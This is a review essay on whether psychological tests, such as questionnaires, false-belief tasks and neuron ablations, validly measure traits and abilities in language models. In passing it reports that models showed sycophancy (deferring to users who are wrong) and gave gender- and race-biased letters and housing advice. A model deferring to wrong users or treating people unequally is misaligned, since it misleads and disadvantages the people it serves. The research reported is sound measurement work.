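*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) compared how 17 models from 2025 or earlier answered questionnaires with how they behaved in related tasks. One questionnaire measured sexism, with items such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men". In the related task, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers counted stereotypically male and female words. The second questionnaire measured racism. For this one, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who said they were black or white, and the researchers checked whether white users got better-off areas. The third measured moral values, and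 the related task was giving advice on everyday dilemmas.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism, for instance, tended to score higher on racism. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's table it is a correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and the same answering habit on both questionnaires could produce it. The models showed such habits. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

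The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models, because one other model could not follow the task instructions. Questionnaire scores for moral values correlated weakly or negatively with the models' advice. The correlations for sexism and racism were moderately to strongly negative, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but showed more bias when recommending neighbourhoods.

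The measures may disagree because training teaches models to reject openly sexist or racist statements without changing how they write a letter. Larger models may be better at recognising such statements, which would lower their questionnaire scores. But the behavioural measures can also be wrong. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". If the researchers used the list as printed, an ordinary letter about a woman would contain more of these words than the same letter about a man, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". A model's sexism score would then depend partly on how often it used pronouns. This problem doesn't affect the housing task, so the result for racism is stronger. However, with only 16 models, a correlation must be beyond about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant.

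### Replies to ordinary questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a behavioural measure closer to everyday use. It was based on 104 questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns, each with five prepared replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, which linked many of the replies to particular values or personality traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply. A model that favoured replies linked to agreeableness, for example, got a high score for agreeableness. This measures a model's preference among fixed replies, which may differ from what it writes freely.

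For each model, they ranked ten values and, separately, the Big Five traits, and compared the rankings from different measures.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Correlations for individual models varied widely, from −0.50 to 0.90 between the replies and the long personality questionnaire, but each is based on a ranking of only five traits, so no single correlation means much. The averages are more informative, and they show the pattern that Campbell and Fiske warned about, in which measures agree much better when they use the same method than when they use different ones.

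Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognised what the questionnaires were measuring. The models did well when asked which trait or value a questionnaire item was about, but very badly when asked the same about the replies. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the share of the variation in a model's answers that depended on which trait an item measured fell from 49% to 24%. In the values questionnaire it fell less, from 53% to 43%, and that drop could be due to chance. This experiment is a useful converging operation, because a stable trait should affect the answers whether or not the item names it. But the rewritten items may also be poorer measures of the trait. Giving them to people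 would help to rule that out.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect when they told models to answer as someone old, young, left-wing or right-wing. The questionnaire scores moved in roughly the direction expected from surveys of real people. The models' preferences among replies also changed, but not consistently in that direction. A researcher who used only questionnaires would greatly overestimate how well the models played these roles.

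### More specific questions

Broad questions about personality may predict particular actions poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares the Big Five with questions about what a model intends to do in a specific situation. In 11 leading models, Big Five scores barely correlated with behaviour (about 0.06 to 0.07). When the models took on personas, their Big Five answers were about as consistent as people's, so inconsistency doesn't explain the weak correlation. Answers about intentions matched behaviour as well as they do in people, as long as the model gave them in the same conversation as the task.

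In that arrangement, the model can read its own answer when it acts, so it may just be staying consistent with that answer. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the agreement disappeared for *sycophancy*, the tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong. It remained for implicit bias, which depends more on training than on the prompt. The result for implicit bias is the best evidence here that a model's description of itself can predict its behaviour, at least for some tendencies.

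Specific questions, however, can resemble the task too closely. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) therefore uses two questionnaires. One measures attitudes to risk and includes gambling items similar to the tasks, and the other is a Big Five questionnaire that never mentions risk. If altering a model's internal activity changed only its gambling and its answers about gambling, the shared wording could be responsible. Shared wording would be a less likely explanation if the Big Five answers changed too.

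### People's answers and actions also disagree

A defender of the questionnaires could reply that psychologists find the same disagreement in humans without concluding that people have no personality. In 2019, Ian Eisenberg and colleagues reported results from 522 adults who had completed 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires related to self-control. Scores on the tasks were only weakly related to scores on the questionnaires. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking and smoking, and the tasks predicted them much less well.

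This is partly because many tasks measure individuals poorly. In 2018, Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner had people do classic tasks, such as the Stroop and flanker tasks, in two sessions three weeks apart. These tasks produce strong average effects, but many did not rank people consistently across the two sessions. Experimenters like tasks in which nearly everyone shows a similar effect, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

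For example, suppose that conflicting colours slow people down by 100 milliseconds on average. People's true delays have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and the error in measuring each person has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The average effect is easy to detect, but the reliability of individual scores is only 15² / (15² + 20²) = 0.36. Now suppose that a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and that what it measures has a true correlation of 0.50 with the delay. Researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.36 × 0.80) = 0.27, about the same as the correlations between questionnaires and replies in Song's study.

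This reply weakens some of the evidence. A weak correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour is unremarkable by human standards. If models differ as little as Zierahn and colleagues found, we should expect weak correlations for the same reason as in the Stroop task.

But unreliable scores and small differences only push correlations towards zero, so they do not explain why models that agree with one statement also tend to agree with its opposite, or why models with lower racism scores gave more biased housing advice. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite. In Song's data, people's questionnaire answers also helped predict which replies they identified with, though this was an easier test because rating how similar a reply is to your own thinking is also self-report.

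The disagreement between questionnaires and behaviour means different things in people and in models. People answer opposite statements consistently, and their answers predict some of what they do. When their answers disagree with their results on tasks, this suggests that the tasks are unreliable for individuals, or that a word like "self-control" covers several different things. Models often answer opposite statements inconsistently on broad questionnaires, so the disagreement with their behaviour is mainly evidence against the questionnaires.

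The disagreement between measures is not good evidence that models lack stable tendencies. When Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training to follow instructions, the models' preferences among replies shifted in broadly similar ways in all four pairs, but these shifts did not match the changes in questionnaire scores. The models' behaviour may therefore be systematic in ways that the questionnaires do not measure.

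To find out whether a model has a general tendency, researchers need to compare its behaviour on different tasks. Jung and colleagues had only one task for each trait, so they could not tell whether a model that wrote sexist reference letters would also, for example, suggest lower salaries for women. If the same models showed unusually strong bias on both tasks, that would be better evidence of a general tendency than agreement among any number of questionnaires.

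## Separate abilities inside brains and language models: evidence from damage

Comparing scores is one way to find out whether two tasks depend on the same ability. Another is to see which tasks fail together when the system is damaged. Neuropsychologists look for such failures in patients who already have brain damage. With a language model, researchers can choose the damage, try thousands of variations and undo each one.

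### Two patients with opposite losses

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could still repeat a short list of digits about as well as other people, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could talk to a researcher and, minutes after she left, not remember meeting her.

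This is a *dissociation*, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. It suggests that short-term and long-term memory depend on different parts of the brain, but the long-term task may simply be harder. Suppose there is only one memory system, and repeating digits takes 30% of its capacity while learning a list of words takes 70%. Damage that left half the capacity would then produce H.M.'s pattern.

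The patient K.F. had the opposite problem. After an accident damaged the left side of his brain, he could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, but Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice found that he learned lists of words normally. The two patients form a *double dissociation*, in which one kind of damage impairs one task and spares another, and a different kind of damage does the reverse.

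Differences in task difficulty cannot explain both patients' results. If both tasks depended only on how much of the same capacity was left, H.M. must have had more of it than K.F., because he repeated digits better. He should then have learned words at least as well as K.F., but he did much worse.

K.F.'s case also shows that a label can be too broad. He remembered digits considerably better when he saw them than when he heard them, so he had lost short-term memory for speech more than short-term memory in general.

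### One system, two patterns

A double dissociation rules out a single pool of capacity, but not a single system with many parts. A keyboard with a broken E key can type "cat" but not "bed", and one with a broken A key can type "bed" but not "cat", even though keyboards don't have separate systems for animal words and furniture words.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, found something similar in a real machine. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game.

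Each of these transistors helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that a particular game happens to need. A neuroscientist who did not know how processors work might conclude that they were Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". They suspect that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

The idea of a Donkey Kong transistor would be more plausible if removing it also stopped other games about jumping over obstacles, such as Pitfall, but not games about shooting. A researcher who claims that part of a system is responsible for an ability should therefore test several tasks that need the ability and several that do not.

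### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine reasoning about the physical world, and nine social reasoning.

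Each task consists of pairs of slightly different inputs with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the task is to identify how he feels. Han and colleagues used only pairs for which the model got both answers right.

They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They multiplied the difference in its activity between the two inputs by the effect that a small increase in its activity would have on the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron whose activity differs by the same amount but doesn't affect the choice of verb would score zero.

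For each task, Han and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random lists of that length would share about two, so the domains are far from completely separate. Even so, when a clustering program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

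The scores only estimate each neuron's importance, so the team also did an ablation. They ran the model on one task, such as predicting the output of a short program, and changed only the neurons identified for another task, such as addition. They replaced those neurons' activity with the activity they would have had on a version of the program with a different output. If the addition neurons matter for predicting the program's output, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

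Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. All six models showed this difference.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
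| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning, and it holds across many tasks, unlike the one between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. The result for social reasoning was weaker and not statistically significant.

The overall average also makes the effect look more even across domains than it is. Formal reasoning accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks that share a domain, and many of its tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points.

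### Did similar wording create the groups?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these topics could therefore form four groups even if they play no part in reasoning.

To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but almost always failed the reasoning tasks, usually because it gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its language neurons formed a separate group, but there was little sign of separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. If the wording of the tasks were enough to produce the reasoning groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

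That comparison is useful but not decisive. GPT-2 barely distinguished the two versions of most reasoning problems, so its scores provide little evidence. A larger model might distinguish the versions and group the problems by topic. A better comparison would be a model that distinguishes the two versions but still gets the answers wrong.

The team also measured how similar the prompts were in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They scored how well neuron overlap and each of these measures recovered the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of wording scored 0.39. After the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. But the effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14) than after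 the other three adjustments (0.38 to 0.47), so similar content probably explains part of the grouping.

These controls do not fully account for the format of the tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template in which the model sees two solved examples and then labels a new case, for example as "floats" or "sinks". The researchers scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so neurons that help the model choose between the labels in the examples could be mistaken for neurons for physics.

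Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples. If format matters, these three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other six social tasks do. Format is unlikely to explain everything, because arithmetic problems written in words and in symbols relied on many of the same neurons.

In some tasks, the paired inputs may also fail to isolate the reasoning. Three of the four logic tasks keep the premises the same and change only whether the question asks which conclusion is right or which is wrong. Neurons that compute what follows from the premises might respond the same way to both versions and so score zero. The method would then find the neurons that respond to "right" and "wrong" instead. Two physical tasks have a similar problem, because they change only words like "easier" and "harder".

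### Are these the right domains?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned each task to a domain based on what researchers know about the matching brain network, but they note that many of these tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner. In one social task, the model must say whether someone who gives orders is the boss or the subordinate. A person might answer that from the meanings of the words, without thinking about anyone's mind.

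The boundaries might also look less clear with other tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that language models use some of the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The eight language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word categories, and none requires the model to interpret a hint or a sarcastic remark. Tasks that do require this would test whether language and social reasoning are still separate when a problem needs both.

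### What the models could still do

H.M.'s surgeon removed tissue, whereas Han and colleagues fed misleading information into neurons that were still working. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also replaced each neuron's activity with its average or with zero. The table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Misleading activity | Average activity | Zero activity |
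|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the main pattern does not depend on the method. But the losses were much smaller, and the model could do most of the tasks without the information these neurons normally carry. The neurons clearly influence the answers, but the experiment does not show that the ability depends on them the way H.M.'s ability to form new memories depended on the tissue he lost.

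### Why earlier studies found less

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for language units in models with a method neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. They compared each unit's activity for sentences with its activity for strings of made-up words and chose the 1% of units with the largest difference. Ablating these units badly damaged language in all ten models tested. After ablation, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

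The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for mathematics units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models and on theory of mind in only four.

Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, and specialised parts might emerge only in larger ones. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used much the same method on larger models, including four of the six that Han and colleagues later tested. Ablating the theory-of-mind units did no more harm than ablating random ones, and ablating the mathematics units lowered theory-of-mind scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind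 units did.

Since the two studies share four models, size cannot be the main reason for the difference. The method is a more likely explanation. Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, and a unit can be very active without affecting the answer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a few neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and that disturbing them ruins a model's performance in general. A search for large differences in activity is also likely to pick out these neurons, so even the clear result for language may partly reflect general damage.

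The studies also differ in what they count as "language". AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated a model's language units, the units that respond to meaningful text, and found that the model could not do any task given in words because it no longer understood the question. Han and colleagues ablated the neurons for grammar, which help to choose between forms such as "is" and "are", and found that reasoning hardly suffered. These results are compatible, but the two studies measure different things.

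Hanna and colleagues looked for the *circuit* behind each of ten tasks, the smallest part of a network that can do the task when the researchers corrupt everything outside it. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks (grammar or vocabulary) and 0.11 when one task involved language and the other involved reasoning or facts. By this measure, the models hardly had a separate language system. But circuits for language tasks did better on other language tasks than on tasks involving reasoning or facts, which suggests that the language circuits had something in common that the overlap did not measure.

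Damage can also fail to reveal separate processes when they share neurons. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and another on the difference. Disabling either neuron damages both tasks. But if the activities are 5 and 3, subtracting 4 from each leaves 1 and −1. The sum is then 0 and the difference is still 2, so only the first task is disrupted.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found double dissociations that ablating individual neurons did not reveal, in small networks trained on simple perception and memory tasks. For two unrelated tasks in one type of network, ablating individual neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, while ablating patterns of activity across many neurons gave scores of up to 0.47. Failing to find specialised neurons is therefore weak evidence that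 a model has no specialised processes.

The earlier results therefore do not refute Han and colleagues, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how researchers choose which parts to damage. The evidence for a separate social system is still weak. Han and colleagues found that social tasks shared more neurons with one another than with other tasks, but the ablation result for these tasks was not significant. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected effect in fewer than half of their models, and Jamaa and colleagues found no effect beyond that of ablating random units. Han and colleagues also left out attention heads, where other researchers have found information about characters' beliefs, so they may have missed part of any separate social system.

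### Many explanations of one small network

In the imagery debate, Anderson thought that only physiological data might settle which code the mind uses. Researchers can get all the data they want from an artificial network, but more than one explanation may still fit the data.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Theirs had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps.

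They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both passed a test much like the one Prakash and colleagues used for beliefs, in which researchers change the activity that supposedly stands for a step in the algorithm and check that the output changes as predicted. Competing explanations can therefore pass the same demanding causal test.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is for them. An explanation also need not be a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions early work that described a network as a machine moving between a limited number of states.

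Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they claim only to show which neurons influence which tasks, not what steps the neurons carry out. But other sets of neurons might support the same tasks, which would also explain why Qwen2.5-32B did so well when its most important neurons carried no useful information.

### Separate neurons, similar scores

Han and colleagues found groups of tasks that resemble human abilities, but the scores of 54 models in CogBattery did not group that way. Both results can be true because Han and colleagues compared parts of a model, while CogBattery compared whole models.

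Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model score 50, 70 and 90 on physical reasoning and 55, 72 and 88 on social reasoning. The scores are almost perfectly correlated because larger models are better at both. Yet an ablation in the large model might lower physical reasoning from 90 to 74 and leave social reasoning at 88. The two abilities would then improve together with model size but depend at least partly on different components.

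The studies also divided abilities differently. CogBattery treats working memory and cognitive control as separate abilities, but in people both depend on the brain network that Han and colleagues matched to formal reasoning. Han and colleagues' 46 tasks include no standard test of either ability, so their results do not show whether a language model has a separate working memory.

Researchers could find out by using the same method on the tests from earlier sections. They would look for the neurons behind operation span and the flanker task, then ablate each set separately and test the model on n-back and the Stroop task. If ablating the operation-span neurons lowered only n-back scores, and ablating the flanker neurons lowered only Stroop scores, that would be evidence for two abilities, even if models that did well on one test usually did well on all of them.

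## Whether the principle transfers to artificial systems

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that in 1904 appeared to solve arithmetic problems, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify composers, answering by tapping a hoof. A study that year concluded that the abilities were genuine. Hans could still perform when his trainer was away, so the trainer was not signalling the answers. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when people's expressions changed slightly as he reached the right number.

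Hans's successes in subjects as different as arithmetic and music had the same cause. To find a shared cause like this, a researcher has to ask what could have made the results agree if the conclusion were false. The table gives the main answer for each line of research on people, animals and language models.

| Conclusion | Results that agreed | What else could have made them agree |
|---|---|---|
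| People search memory one item at a time | Response times rise with memory load in several tasks | A parallel search with limited capacity |
| Mental images are like pictures | Response times rise with distance and angle | A description code with a suitable process, or knowledge of how long seeing takes |
| Infants understand false beliefs | Three methods gave positive results | Chance successes in small studies, with failures unpublished |
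| Chimpanzees understand what others see | Success in food contests and with films | Rules about observable behaviour |
| Language models have large working memories | High scores on several span tasks | The items stay in the model's input |
| Language models have a theory of mind | High scores on many false-belief tests | Familiar stories, or tracking who put what where |
| Language models have stable personalities | Consistent answers within questionnaires | A habit of giving high or low answers |
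| Language models have separate abilities, as brains do | Tasks in the same domain share neurons in six models | Similar content and format |

Researchers found the problem in the infant studies by repeating the experiments with larger samples. In the other cases, they needed experiments for which the rival explanation predicted a different result.

### What transfers and what might not

The rule that independent evidence counts for more comes from probability theory and is not specific to minds. It applies to thermometer readings and witness testimony, so it should also apply to language models. But to use it, psychologists also rely on particular tests, on assumptions linking test results to cognition, and on long experience of how those tests go wrong. Nearly all of that experience comes from people and animals.

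Two tests that are independent for people may therefore share a confound for a model, as the span tasks do. Tests can also share a confound for people that is absent for a model. For example, a tired person may do badly on every test that day, but a model doesn't get tired.

Speed (2023) made an early case for transfer in *Assessing the nature of large language models*. Speed gave GPT-3.5 a set of cognitive and personality tests four times between 1 June and 10 July 2023. In one test, the task is to find a word that links three others, such as "soda" for "fountain", "baking" and "pop". GPT-3.5's score on this test ranged from 9% to 45%. Speed argued that experimental psychology relies on converging operations, and that researchers should check whether early reports of new abilities hold for different materials, versions, models, architectures and dates before accepting them.

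This use of the term is looser than the original, because it requires the same result in many conditions rather than experiments that eliminate rival explanations. One of Speed's findings shows why the difference matters. The neuroticism score was 3.25 across dates, instructions and models, even when GPT-3.5 adopted a negative persona and when GPT-4 or two other chatbots took the test. The answers to individual questions varied, so the models were not just repeating the same responses. Speed could not explain the constant score, and it would be rash to conclude that all these models were equally neurotic.

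Mitchell's proposal is closer to the original idea. It consists of six principles from research on infants and animals. Mitchell advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test alternative explanations with control experiments, and vary the test materials. They should also investigate how a system reaches its answers, distinguish a missing ability from a failure with some other cause, and study errors and negative results.

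Mitchell's group applied several of these principles to puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The models received the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. When OpenAI's o3 and two other leading models of 2025 produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules they stated relied on the numerical values of the colour codes, which people looking at coloured squares never see. Scoring only whether the grids were correct would not have revealed these differences.

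### The same test may measure something else

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the number is not a pulse. They argue that researchers need to establish *measurement invariance* before comparing models with people. A test has this property if two test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. A simple version describes the score on question *i* as

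score = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × trait + error

Here λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the question reflects the trait, and α*ᵢ* is the expected score when the trait is zero. Full invariance requires both numbers, and the spread of the errors, to be the same for people and models. If only λ*ᵢ* is the same, researchers can compare differences between models with differences between people, but they cannot compare a model's score directly with a person's. On a digit span test, for example, a model would score higher than a person even if their working memories were equal, because the digits stay in the model's input.

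Similar average scores do not show that a test works the same way for people and models. On the personality questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues use as an example, people's averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because of reverse-scoring, a respondent who gave the same answer to every question would score 3, and one who answered at random would usually score close to 3. A model may therefore have an average close to people's without having anything like a human personality.

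In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2027) argues that what a score could mean depends on who or what is responding. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. Other researchers reversed many of these preferences just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Trott (2026) uses the term *differential construct validity* for the possibility that one task measures different things in people and models. Trott suggests looking for it by checking whether different tests agree, comparing how abilities develop, and examining the mechanisms behind a model's answers. The mechanisms matter because people and models may give similar responses based on different internal representations, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns.

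This is a serious objection to any claim that a model has more or less of a human trait than people do. It is weaker against experiments that compare two explanations of one model's behaviour. For example, when Prakash and colleagues altered Llama's internal activity and it answered "beer", they did not need to know how a person would have scored.

### When the experiments are in the training text

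The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a different problem in an essay that YFile (2023) reproduced. The essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel, and compares language models with animals. An animal in pain may nurse its wound, give up something it values to avoid a severe stimulus, or come to prefer a place where it received pain relief. No single sign is decisive, but when an octopus shows many different signs, the best explanation is that it can feel, because it cannot have learned them from humans.

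A language model can imitate signs of feeling because its training text contains many descriptions of feelings that people found convincing, and probably discussions of which signs count as evidence. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*, and stress that a system can game a test without intending to deceive.

The gaming problem is an unusually broad shared confound because it can affect every behavioural test. Published psychology contains test questions, correct answers, the reasoning behind them and the mistakes people typically make. Pylyshyn suspected that people who imagined scanning Kosslyn's island were using their knowledge of seeing. A model given the same task could use knowledge of the experiment itself, reporting times that rise with distance because articles describe that result in people.

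Speed asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they had seen certain puzzles before, and found no relation between their replies and their success. This is a weak check for exposure, because a model's reply may not reflect what was in its training text. Writing new questions is better, though the model may still have been trained on tests of the same type.

The problem is worse for claims about feelings than for claims about abilities. A system could learn from text to describe pain convincingly without feeling any, but if it learns from textbooks how to solve new equations, it has that ability. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that critics who attribute a model's success to memorisation often fail to show how much the model relies on memory, or to explain why that would rule out cognition, given that people also use memory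 in reasoning tests. Still, if a model saw relevant material in training, a correct answer is weaker evidence that it used a particular process or would succeed in unfamiliar situations.

Removing the exposure can leave a system unable to understand the test. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to test for consciousness only in AI systems that have no access to information about consciousness. A language model without that information would presumably not understand the test. The problem is less severe for most cognitive tests. For example, developers could leave published false-belief experiments out of the training data and still include millions of ordinary sentences about what people think.

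In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) still expects researchers to combine many lines of evidence, since no single test of sentience is likely to be decisive. Birch proposes discounting any sign of sentience that an AI system may have gamed, and looking for computational features that theories of consciousness describe, especially if a model has developed them without its designers' help. The earlier essay held that these theories were not ready to guide such a search. But the book's standard is lower, because the features only have to show a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore.

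### Why thousands of models may count as a few

Researchers often try to strengthen a conclusion by testing more models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified versions of a few originals. If an original has learned a shortcut, its modified versions probably use it too.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the 4,500 models come from 45 originals, with 100 versions of each, and that the scores of two versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average score, the whole collection is worth only as much as

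4,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 89

independent models. People also resemble one another, of course, but psychologists usually want to draw conclusions about people. It is less clear what population a collection of language models represents, or even whether researchers should treat one model as an individual or as a population.

Scores can also agree because they depend on model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that when researchers use standard statistical methods to look for general abilities behind many test scores, the main "ability" they find often just reflects size. If two tests each correlate 0.8 with size, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if they share nothing else. If the observed correlation is 0.80, size explains only part of it, and holding size constant reduces it to (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 −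 0.64) = 0.44.

Larger models may really be better at both tasks, so size cannot be dismissed as just an artefact. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. It fitted leaderboard results better than a standard model that ignored size. It also predicted scores on new tests better than a method that ignored measurement error.

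### Centaur and the problem of imitation

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues built to predict what people do in psychological experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices well, including in some altered experiments, and fine-tuning made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity. The team presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

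Centaur's success across so many experiments is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that its developers trained it specifically to match human responses, so we would expect a close match whether or not it uses human-like processes. They call the step from human-like results to human-like processes the *ascription fallacy*.

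Da Pelo and colleagues also checked whether other language models could match people's behaviour without Centaur's special training. They used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one set of options and occasionally to another, and later choices indicate whether the participant is planning ahead. They gave the models information about the task's structure but did not train them on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without task-specific training also agreed closely with brain-imaging data.

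These results show that a model can achieve a similar match without Centaur's training. Centaur might still work as people do, because the other models also learned from human text and might have acquired similar processes. Da Pelo and colleagues argue separately against that possibility, on the grounds that the models' structure has little in common with what cognitive theories require. Without that argument, the experiment leaves open whether Centaur works as people do, much as Sternberg's straight lines left his question open. Centaur's predictions for altered experiments are better evidence than its predictions for familiar ones, because imitation is less likely to succeed as experiments become less like those in its training.

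### Should researchers abandon human tests?

Sühr and colleagues call on researchers to stop using human tests to evaluate AI and to develop tests specifically for AI. The new tests could measure traits that distinguish models from one another but have no human counterpart, and leave out traits such as anxiety that may be meaningless for a model. Speed similarly worried that researchers who use human intelligence as their main comparison might fail to recognise a different kind of intelligence.

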